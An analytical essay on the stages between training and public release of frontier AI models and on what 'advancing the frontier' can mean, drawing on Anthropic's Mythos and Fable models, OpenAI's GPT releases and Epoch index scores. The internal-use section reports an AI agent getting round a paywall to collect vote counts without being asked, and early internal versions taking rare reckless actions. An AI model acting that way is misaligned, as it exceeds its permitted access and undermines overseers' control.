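# From Internal Use to Public Release: When a Frontier AI Model Begins to Advance the Frontier

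## The stages between training a model and releasing it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence when its developer builds it. After training such a model, developers usually give access first to a few of their own staff, then to most of their staff, then to selected outsiders, and finally to the public, if at all. This process can take months, and people are already using the model for work during much of that time.

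The dates of the early stages are public for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and the company's safety tests. On 7 April the company announced, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Apple, Google, Microsoft and several dozen other organisations would use the model to find flaws in important software, and that it had no plan to make the model generally available. Many of these organisations had already been using it for several weeks. On 26 March, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that "early access customers" were trying it out. It did so because a draft announcement had leaked from a publicly searchable data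 store, where the company had left it.

By the middle of April, more than fifty organisations could use Mythos Preview, but the public could not. On the same day, Anthropic had called it an "unreleased frontier model" in the Glasswing announcement and the most cyber-capable model "we have released" in the system card. Both descriptions are fair, which suggests that classifying models only as released or unreleased is too coarse.

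### Weights, checkpoints and safeguards

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). One product name can therefore refer to several models. In February, staff had an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, while most of the evaluations in the system card concern the final one. For some of its risk assessments, Anthropic also used a "helpful only" version with no safeguards.

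Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that limit what a user can get from a model. Developers combine several because any one of them can fail, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. In tests that the report cites, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), when OpenAI prepared its three GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, it trained all of them to behave safely and fitted two with classifiers that check the model's output as it is written and can stop an answer midway. It also ran systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Training changes the model's weights, but the other safeguards run outside them, so a developer can serve the same weights to two groups of people under quite different limits.

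That kind of control depends on hosted access, in which the developer runs the model on its own servers or a cloud provider's, and users send requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software calls the model). With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with the hardware can run, alter and share the model. "Deployment" has a less consistent meaning than these terms. *Staged release*, an online essay on the practice, counts use inside the company as deployment and keeps "release" for use outside it, but not all companies and laws use the words this way.

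### Eight stages

A stage is a period in which a defined group of people may use a model for defined purposes. Eight stages, in roughly this order, cover most of what frontier developers do in 2026.

1. Restricted internal testing. A small team examines a checkpoint before colleagues can put it to work. Anthropic held Mythos Preview at this point for 24 hours. OpenAI has a comparable gate, a "blocking alignment evaluation" before internal use, which it describes in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra.
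2. Broad internal use, also called internal deployment. Staff use the model in their daily work. Increasingly that work is AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI models, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).
3. External red teamers. Outsiders attack the model, with the developer's permission, to find dangerous abilities or ways round its safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access for such people, from black-box (they see only the answers) to white-box (they can inspect the model's internals).
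4. Government testers. Public bodies evaluate the model for risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their most capable models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, the trade publication teiss reported.
5. Partner previews. Selected organisations use the model for their own work ahead of everybody else. For GPT-5.6 there were 20 of them, according to Quartz (2026).
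6. Trusted access. A standing programme gives vetted users capabilities or relaxed safeguards that the public does not get. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals, has had three tiers since October 2026.
7. General availability. Any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model. The first model of the Mythos class to get this far was Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).
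8. Open weights. Anyone can download the model.

Few models pass through all eight stages. Some never leave the company that made them, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats as one of the ordinary cases. Others take the stages in a different order, or several at once. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". The trusted-access programme therefore also served as a partner preview. GPT-5.6 went from its 20 partners to a broad release after some weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, but OpenAI had arranged to keep reserving the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. On 9 June Anthropic launched one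 underlying model at two stages: as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners.

A model can also return to an earlier stage. Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 while US export controls applied to it, and later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to the company's page on a successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

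The boundaries between neighbouring stages are also unclear. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* collects definitions of internal deployment that differ on who may have access. One includes systems that only employees "and perhaps" a few invited external experts can use, while Meta's covers only models available exclusively to its own personnel. Giving a contracted red teamer access is therefore still internal deployment under the first definition, but not under Meta's. Anthropic's work with customers in March is similarly hard to classify. The company told Nolan that it was working with them "to test the model", which sounds like external testing, but according to the leaked draft, the aim was to give organisations a head start in hardening their own code, which means using the model for real work.

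### What sets the stages apart

The number of people with access is the most visible difference between the stages. It grows from a testing team to a company's staff, then to a few dozen organisations (Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more, in over fifteen countries), then to anybody. But it is a poor guide to what the model's use can bring about, because people use the model for such different purposes at each stage. A red teamer and a partner may send the model the same request, but the red teamer uses the answer to write a report about the model, while the partner uses it to repair software. Anthropic's terms limited the Glasswing partners to cybersecurity. Staff have no such restriction, and what they make with a model may be the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) emphasises that decisions about internal use today shape what future products can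 do.

Safeguards mostly tighten as the audience grows. Anthropic monitored its Mythos Preview partners for misuse but did not block their exchanges, because it had vetted them. In generally available models with strong cyber skills, it planned to block prohibited uses and many legitimate but risky ones. The public can therefore end up with the most limited version of a model, though how limited depends on the task. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share one underlying model. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable, the public version, and 75.3% for Mythos, the restricted one, and attributes the gap to safeguards. Outside cybersecurity and biology, then, the public version may offer nearly all of the underlying model's capabilities.

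A developer can withdraw access from any hosted user, as happened to the Mythos 5 customers, but loses that control at the last stage, when it publishes the model's weights. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, warns in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that a developer is then "in effect" unable to decommission the systems that others build with those weights.

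The stages also differ in what outsiders learn. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Developers don't normally publish anything comparable when internal use begins, and the public heard nothing about Mythos Preview for a month after 24 February. Charnock and colleagues find limited outside oversight of internal deployment and little guidance on what a company should disclose about it. They propose that developers report on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

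Staff and testers do not pay for the model. Glasswing partners started with credits, of which Anthropic promised up to $100 million, and were then to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The same users of the same model therefore go from participants in a "research preview" to customers, and a company can earn revenue from a model that it never offers to the public.

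### How developers came to release models in steps

OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English. In February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model for fear of malicious use and publish a much smaller one, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights). OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, it studied misuse and shared the models with research partners, whose findings, it wrote in August, might still change the plan. By November other developers had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer did much to limit access to such models, but OpenAI completed the staged release to give the field a full test case.

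"Staged" then referred to the size of the model. OpenAI released progressively larger versions, and anyone could download each one. Today the word means that a few people get the strong model immediately while the rest wait. *Staged release* notes this change and finds the newer meaning vague. It is also lukewarm about the practice, because releases at the time of writing seldom advanced the frontier by much and so there was little need to smooth the jumps. But it makes an exception for a time when even fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. That exception now looks more relevant than the general argument, because in September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

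*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose a model's early users, partly so that auditors would not fear losing their access after an unflattering report. No such board chose the partners for the preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the preview at the US government's request and shared the partners' names with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers".

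The best-known classification of release stages is Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which draws on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. It has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. (Solaiman uses "hosted" more narrowly, for a simple interface such as a chat window.) More open release makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control, while staying at the closed end concentrates power in a few rich companies. At the middle levels, developers also choose between gated access, for selected people, and public access. Gated models can leak, and the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion appeared online 12 days after the company first offered it in hosted form.

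Most of these distinctions concern the range from limited to open access, and far fewer concern the stages before general availability. "Fully closed" covers both a model known only to a select group inside the company and one that the whole company uses every day. A partner preview and a permanent trusted-access programme would both count as gated API access. Partnership on AI uses four categories: open access, restricted API and hosted access, closed development, and research release. Its "closed development" is broader than "fully closed" because it includes limited testing by outsiders, and it covers the first four stages in the list above. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that schemes like Solaiman's describe decisions a developer makes about its own interface. The GPT-5.6 preview has since called into question the assumption that these decisions are the developer's.

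A later paper, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), separates release from access. Release means making a component available, while access is people's practical ability to use it, which depends on resources, technical usability and usefulness for the task. For instance, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, whereas anyone could send requests to the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $3 per million input tokens. The distinction also applies to the stages before release. An engineer at the developer, with ample computing power and few filters, may have far more practical access to a model than a member of the public ever will, even though the model has not been released in the ordinary sense of the word.

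These stages matter to the argument about whether certain companies should exist in their present form. Some developers who think advanced AI is dangerous have built frontier models anyway. They or their supporters have defended this on the condition that the developers would not advance the frontier, meaning that they would not make the leading edge of AI capability move further or sooner than it otherwise would. Applying that condition requires deciding at which stage a model can break it. If that stage is general availability, nothing Anthropic did with Mythos Preview could have broken the condition, however much its staff and partners gained from using the model. If it is the start of broad internal use, any breach dates from 24 February, a month before the public had heard the model's name.

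## What it can mean to advance the frontier

The answer to whether Anthropic advanced the frontier with Mythos Preview in February, in April or not at all depends on the meaning of "advance the frontier". People use the phrase to mean at least five things, each with a yes-or-no test.

1. Existence. A more capable model now exists. The test is whether it can do more than every model that anyone had built before it.
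2. Research capacity. The model's owner can build the next one sooner. The test is whether the next model would take longer if staff had to work without this one.
3. Rivals' knowledge and incentives. Competitors learn something or feel pressed to move faster. The test is whether any competitor changed its research or its timetable because of the model.
4. Capability in use. People outside the company can do things they could not do before. The test is whether some outsider can now complete a task that was beyond them with the tools they already had.
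5. Copying. Outsiders can reproduce the capability from the model's outputs, from leaked methods or from its weights. The test is whether another developer can now match the model with less time or money than it would have needed on its own.

The existence test is harder to apply than it looks, because models rank differently in different domains. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), mainly because it excelled at writing code to exploit known software flaws. According to the newsletter writer Todd, outsiders thought its general ability was roughly on trend. Even the best all-round model does not lead on every test. In a comparison that Anthropic published, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. A claim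 about the frontier therefore needs to specify a domain or a way of averaging over domains.

### Which stage can satisfy which sense

If people use the model only for the purpose of each stage and keep their agreements, the five senses first become possible as follows.

| Stage | Senses it can be the first to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Restricted internal testing | Existence |
| Broad internal use | Research capacity |
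| External red teamers | None |
| Government testers | None |
| Partner previews | Capability in use; rivals' knowledge and incentives |
| Trusted access | None, unless it comes before any partner preview |
| General availability | Copying, from outputs |
| Open weights | None, but copying becomes trivial |

If advancing the frontier means that a more capable model exists, the advance happens during training, and restricted testing only reveals it. Research capacity increases later, with broad internal use, when engineers start using the model for AI R&D. A strict reader could place that increase earlier, because the company also learns from a successful training run which methods work, even if nobody ever uses the model.

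Red teamers and government testers add nothing new, because they only evaluate the model, and rivals learn nothing as long as the findings stay confidential. Preview partners use the model to get work done, so its capability is in use. A preview also tends to inform competitors, since companies usually announce it and dozens of organisations see what the model can do. Google, a frontier developer, was one of the Glasswing partners.

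Trusted access brings in more users of the same sort. With GPT-6 Astra, trusted access came first, so both of the partner preview's entries apply to it instead. General availability lets in customers the developer has not vetted, and some of them may use the model's outputs to train a competing model, which is called distillation. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind in June. The public Fable 5 has guardrails against distillation-related queries that its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, lacks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Open weights let people download a copy of the model itself.

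Leaks and theft can bring any of the later entries forward. If someone stole the weights during restricted testing, the theft would satisfy the copying test before most of the company's staff had used the model.

### How the senses come apart

During the 24 hours in which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to testing, the model existed but did little for the company's research. Conversely, a model can help its developer's research without being the world's most capable model. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 with a score of 152.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. The best released model at the time scored 158.6. Any help Muse Spark gave Meta's engineers brought Meta's next model closer, even though the world's most capable model was no better than before.

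A company's research capacity can grow without rivals noticing, as Anthropic's may have in the month before the leak of 26 March. People outside the company can also use a model before rivals hear of it, as early-access customers were already doing with Mythos Preview when the leak happened.

A release can affect rivals without producing a more capable model. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, scores 126.5 on the index, against 126.2 for the original GPT-4, released almost a year earlier. The uncertainty on both scores is several times the gap. Critics nevertheless accused Anthropic of pushing the frontier. The essay *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that the release probably slowed progress. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices, and investors would pay for a share of the profits. With several comparable products, investors can't tell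 who will win and expect thinner profits, so instead of X billion dollars going to OpenAI, perhaps a third of X goes to each of OpenAI and Anthropic. The essay offers no data for that fraction, and visible competition could just as well attract more money in total. Still, the argument shows that a release can either speed rivals up or slow them down, so evidence that it affected them isn't enough to show that it sped them up.

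When a developer changes who has access to a model, the capability in use changes even though the model already existed. When Anthropic extended Glasswing, the new partners gained abilities that had existed for months. It is harder to say how much they gained. Across 21 notable organisations, disclosures of serious software vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, before any model of the Mythos class was generally available. In June the same organisations disclosed around 1,500 such vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

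That looks like new capability in use, but Epoch AI cautions that partners were searching with Anthropic's credits, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for as thorough a search. In curl, a heavily audited code library that people had already checked with several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The evidence for a new ability is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

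Use and copying of a model can occur independently. A partner can repair its software with a model's answers without knowing how to build the model, and a rival that stole the weights could keep them for its own research without letting the public use the model.

### Reaching the frontier, matching a rival and adding risk

A developer reaches the frontier when its model is about as capable as the best. OpenAI did so in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1 when the record was Fable 5's 162.5. A developer can also match a rival's older model without reaching the frontier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 roughly equalled the score of GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released in February, but OpenAI had released a better model by then. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 4.7 advanced the frontier in the existence sense, but they may have done so in other senses, for example by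 helping their developers' research or by worrying a competitor.

A model can add risk without advancing general capability. A week after Fable 5 appeared, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which scores about ten points lower. Because nobody can withdraw open weights, GLM-5.2 may have added more risk than a stronger hosted model would. An advance can also reduce some risks, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first.

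### The counterfactual test

Each of the five tests involves a comparison with a world in which the developer did not build or share the model. If a rival would have matched the model a month later, the model advances the frontier by at most a month, and the effects of the capability would have followed anyway with the same delay.

For research capacity, the gain is smaller than the head start. Suppose a model lets its owner's staff work *r* times as fast, and they get it *L* months earlier than they would have got an equivalent. The next model then arrives *L*(1 − 1/*r*) months sooner. With a head start of one month and staff working 1.5 times as fast (a number chosen only for illustration), they do an extra half month's work. That work would have taken them a third of a month at the faster pace, so the next model comes about ten days sooner. The one-month limit is less certain for the effect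 on rivals' incentives, because two companies at the front may press each other harder than either would press the rest of the field if it led alone.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the model, but the length of past leads gives some idea. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new model took the record about every seven and a half weeks on average. Many of those records passed from one OpenAI model to the next, so they are weak evidence of what other companies would have done. The time until a different company catches up is a better guide. Fable 5 caught up 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro set a record on 23 April 2026. Even this could overstate OpenAI's real lead, since Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview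 since February and nobody outside the company could place it on the index.

### A five-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against an earlier best of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The scale of the index is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability *C* to its expected score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

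expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The effect of a five-point gain in capability depends on the slope. Moving from 145 to 150 raises the expected score from 49% to 59% on the WeirdML benchmark and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

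To turn points into time, one needs a rate. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The lead is then

(174 − 169) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months.

Epoch measured a rate of 6 points a year for models of the older type, and at that rate the same five points would have been a ten-month lead. A lead measured in months therefore depends partly on how fast everyone else is improving.

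The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Epoch's trend line was at about 168 in mid-November. Fable 5.2 was six points above it, or five months ahead, at the top of the range Epoch expected for the next record (roughly 164 to 174). The trend is a reasonable estimate of progress without Anthropic because twelve of the thirteen record-setting models behind it came from OpenAI and Google, but it is a poor estimate if those companies were moving faster because of Anthropic.

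Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models at the top of the index. If OpenAI would have released its model on the same day regardless, Fable 5.2 brought this level of capability forward by about a week. That estimate could be too low, because OpenAI may have released early in response. The figure of 4.3 months is how long the old trend would take to cover five points, and it doesn't measure how far Anthropic moved the frontier.

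The scores also change, because Epoch recalculates all of them as new results come in. In June, ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In the data behind Epoch's July article on GPT-4's lead, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3. In the September data, Fable 5 leads again, by 0.8. So whether Fable 5 advanced the frontier in the existence sense depends on the version of the index. A five-point margin is safer, though the 90% intervals for the leading models of mid-2026 are about six points wide. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page on an older model, already lists the best score as 173.

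### How the index treats models that nobody can buy

Epoch's formula can score a model that is not on sale, because it uses only benchmark results and makes no assumption about release date, developer or computing power. It does require at least four usable results, and these are seldom public for an unreleased model. Epoch's data has a category for "Unreleased" systems, but the one example in the July data, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, has no score. The data behind the trend dates every model by its release and does not include Mythos Preview. The trend of 14 points a year therefore describes released models, and the best model in existence may be some way above it.

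Mythos Preview did get a cybersecurity score while only partners had access to it, because the cybersecurity version of the index draws on extra benchmarks and enough testers and partners had published results. Epoch found two versions of the model in those results, an early checkpoint close to GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that partners received in April. This explains some of the disagreement about how good the model was.

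Developers can also score their own models. Starting with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's system cards include an index that uses Epoch's method but adds the company's internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. This lets Anthropic measure any lead it has before outsiders know about it. Outsiders cannot directly compare Anthropic's scores with Epoch's because few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, as *Epoch AI*, an online note about the organisation, points out.

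### The same lead withheld, previewed or sold

Suppose Anthropic had kept Fable 5.2 for its own staff. In the existence sense, the frontier would still have advanced by the full five points. In the research capacity sense, the advance would be whatever the staff gained from the model. If they would otherwise have waited 4.3 months for an equivalent, and the model made them 1.5 times as fast, then by the formula above the next model would arrive about six weeks sooner. Barring a leak or a theft, the frontier would not have advanced in the other three senses, and the best score on Epoch's index would still be 169.

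A preview doesn't change the model's contribution to the frontier when that is measured by existence or research capacity. When it is measured by capability in use, the model's lead now counts, but only for a few dozen organisations and only for the work their terms allow. Rivals who hear about the preview know that such a model is possible, and may bring their own plans forward. Copying depends on whether the partners keep their agreements. The index might show a score for the model in one field, as it did for Mythos Preview.

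Selling the model doesn't advance the frontier in the sense of existence, because the model already existed, though its score of 174 now appears on the index. It adds to research capacity only indirectly, through revenue and what the company learns from customers. Rivals can now test the model, and anyone can try to copy it from its outputs, within the limits set by its safeguards. Capability in use rises for every customer, but unevenly, and someone who only wants help with emails gains very little from the five-point lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges the model no appreciable improvement on Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but well worth having for difficult, complex or long tasks.

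### Whether only one of the senses matters

Some people hold that only public capability matters. While a model stays inside a company, criminals can't use it to write malware, hospitals can't use it to find bugs, and it doesn't compete for other companies' customers. Public capability is also the only kind that outsiders can check, so a promise about anything else is hard to enforce. This view assumes that a model does little to speed up its owner's research, or that any speed-up will show in released models early enough for people to respond. Hong's results give the view some support, since none of the six models tested on Epoch's real work, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. But a model that falls short of a good employee can still make good employees faster. If it makes them much faster, a company could release nothing for a year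 and end with a larger lead than it started with.

Others hold that a model's existence alone matters, because the rest is only a matter of time. On this view, the developer will use the model, competitors will find out, and commercial pressure or theft will spread the capability outside the company. Mythos Preview fits this pattern rather well, since a public model of the same class, Fable 5, followed 15 weeks after staff began using the original, despite Anthropic's stated plans in April. The view assumes that nobody can hold a capability back for long enough to make a difference. That assumption fits the general course of events better than the details, because those 15 weeks gave defenders time to repair software, and Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked. And if a company did keep a model secret and let no one use it, the model's existence would change nothing that anyone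 has reason to care about.

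## Use inside the company that built the model

Anthropic's staff were the first to use Mythos Preview for real work. If advancing the frontier includes building the next model faster, their use of it may matter more than anything the partners did later.

### Who counts as inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". This clearly covers employees. It is less clear whether it covers people who work for the company but aren't employees, such as contractors, because "for" could refer to who uses the model or to whose purposes it serves.

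The two readings give different results for a freelance engineer who uses an unreleased model to repair the developer's training code. The freelancer is not on the payroll, but all of the work goes to the developer. Reading the definition by purpose seems better here, because the freelancer advances work on the next model just as an employee would.

A cloud host, the company that rents out the servers, holds the model's weights, but its staff don't normally send the model any requests. Use therefore stays internal, although a thief could now steal the weights from a second place. If the host's engineers get accounts for their own work, the host becomes a preview partner.

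Outside experts with company accounts are harder to classify. They may see the same interface as employees, but they use the model to evaluate it, and the word "exclusively" seems to rule them out. Their work is better described as external testing, whatever account they use.

The definition limits who can use a model, but the model can still affect people outside the company. Meta used its internal system TestGen-LLM on the code of Instagram and Facebook, so the public ran software that the system had helped to write. Internal agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools) can also act on the outside world directly. Anthropic confirmed to Axios that, during an internal statistics project, Claude got round a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, though nobody had asked it to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as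 Fast* (2026) lists that report among its related stories.

### From a testing team to the whole company

When a small team tests a checkpoint, it learns about the model but has little other effect. Broad use within the company gives the model work to do, and usually the permissions needed to do it. Stix and colleagues divide these into permissions to read (such as the company's code and data), write (new code and tools) and execute (running that code or adding it to the company's own). A model with all three could propose a way to improve training, write the code to test it, run the experiment and merge the result. In 2025 this was speculation, and they said there was no public evidence about what internal systems could access.

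They also expected safeguards to be weaker inside the company. A developer makes its public models safe partly to protect its reputation and please its customers, and both reasons matter less when the users are its own staff. Safeguards also often make a model less capable, so engineers in a hurry have a reason to do without them.

A developer can nevertheless check a model before broad use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems while interacting with them. So, for the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before giving staff an early version. Anthropic calls the review successful in the system card, and opened the model to staff on 24 February.

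Later events suggest that a one-day review can miss problems. In the same card, Anthropic describes problematic actions by early internal versions, and problems in its own safety processes that it found after using the model internally. It judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures, but still reported rare cases of reckless behaviour carried out with great skill. Testers can easily miss rare behaviour in a day, and much more of it will turn up once a whole company is using the model. The review was also meant only to protect Anthropic's infrastructure, so a perfectly obedient model would have passed it while speeding up AI research as much as its users liked.

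### How long the stage lasts

OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. The company finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 and released it to the public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues collected these cases from scattered public remarks and warn that the evidence is limited.

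Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. Staff were its only users for at most 30 of those days, since Anthropic confirmed on 26 March that customers were already trying it.

The internal period looks much shorter than it did in 2022, but the field also moves faster. At the rate Epoch AI measured for the older type of model, six points a year on its capabilities index, the frontier would have moved about three points during GPT-4's six-month internal period. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, it moves about 1.6 points during a 42-day period. The internal period has therefore shrunk by three quarters in days, but only by about half when measured by how far the rest of the field advances. An engineer in 2026 can also hand far more of the work to the model than one in 2022 could.

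Stix and colleagues expected companies to use models internally for longer before release, and perhaps never to release some of them. AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest workers, so a model that could do their job might be worth more in-house than on sale. Withholding it would also prevent rivals from using it. Safe Superintelligence already plans to offer no product until it has built a superintelligence.

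Later events support the motive better than the prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But the company has kept selling its models. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, which is hard to pay for without customers.

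### The case that the frontier advances here

The argument for placing the advance at this stage is that staff use the new model for AI R&D, which speeds up their research and brings the next model sooner. No outsider needs to use the current model for this to happen, so a developer can advance the frontier without releasing anything.

The argument is appealing largely because it requires no assumptions about leaks, rivals or customers, but each of its steps has to hold. Staff might use the model mostly for other things, they might feel faster without being faster, or something other than their speed might determine when the next model is ready.

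There is now little doubt that staff use the models for AI R&D, at least at Anthropic. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to go public. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more reliable than the exact share.

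The effect on research speed is harder to establish. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company reported more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter, but that does not mean research was going 45 times as fast.

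Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents more than double a researcher's total output under all the standard economic models. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree.

The discussion under Kwa's note shows why the eightfold increase in code is hard to interpret. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each result needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work, and would produce twice as many results and twice as much code. They could produce eight times as much code only if some of it was wasted. So the eightfold figure means either that researchers can replace other work with coding, for instance by trying many ideas instead of thinking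 hard about a few, or that much of the extra code adds little. One commenter suspected something like the latter, that people test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

Asking staff how much faster AI makes them has not worked well either. In the spring, Anthropic appeared to endorse a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a natural reading, the company would then be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. A low-confidence guess in the discussion put the multiplier at about 1.55.

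METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and had similar doubts about the company's staff survey. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic looked for full automation of research and missed the possibility of a large acceleration well before that.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

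Examining the models gives the best evidence on whether they are arriving sooner. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse data.

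METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

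In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Adding the recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that case much harder to defend. People inside the company were therefore best placed to notice the acceleration.

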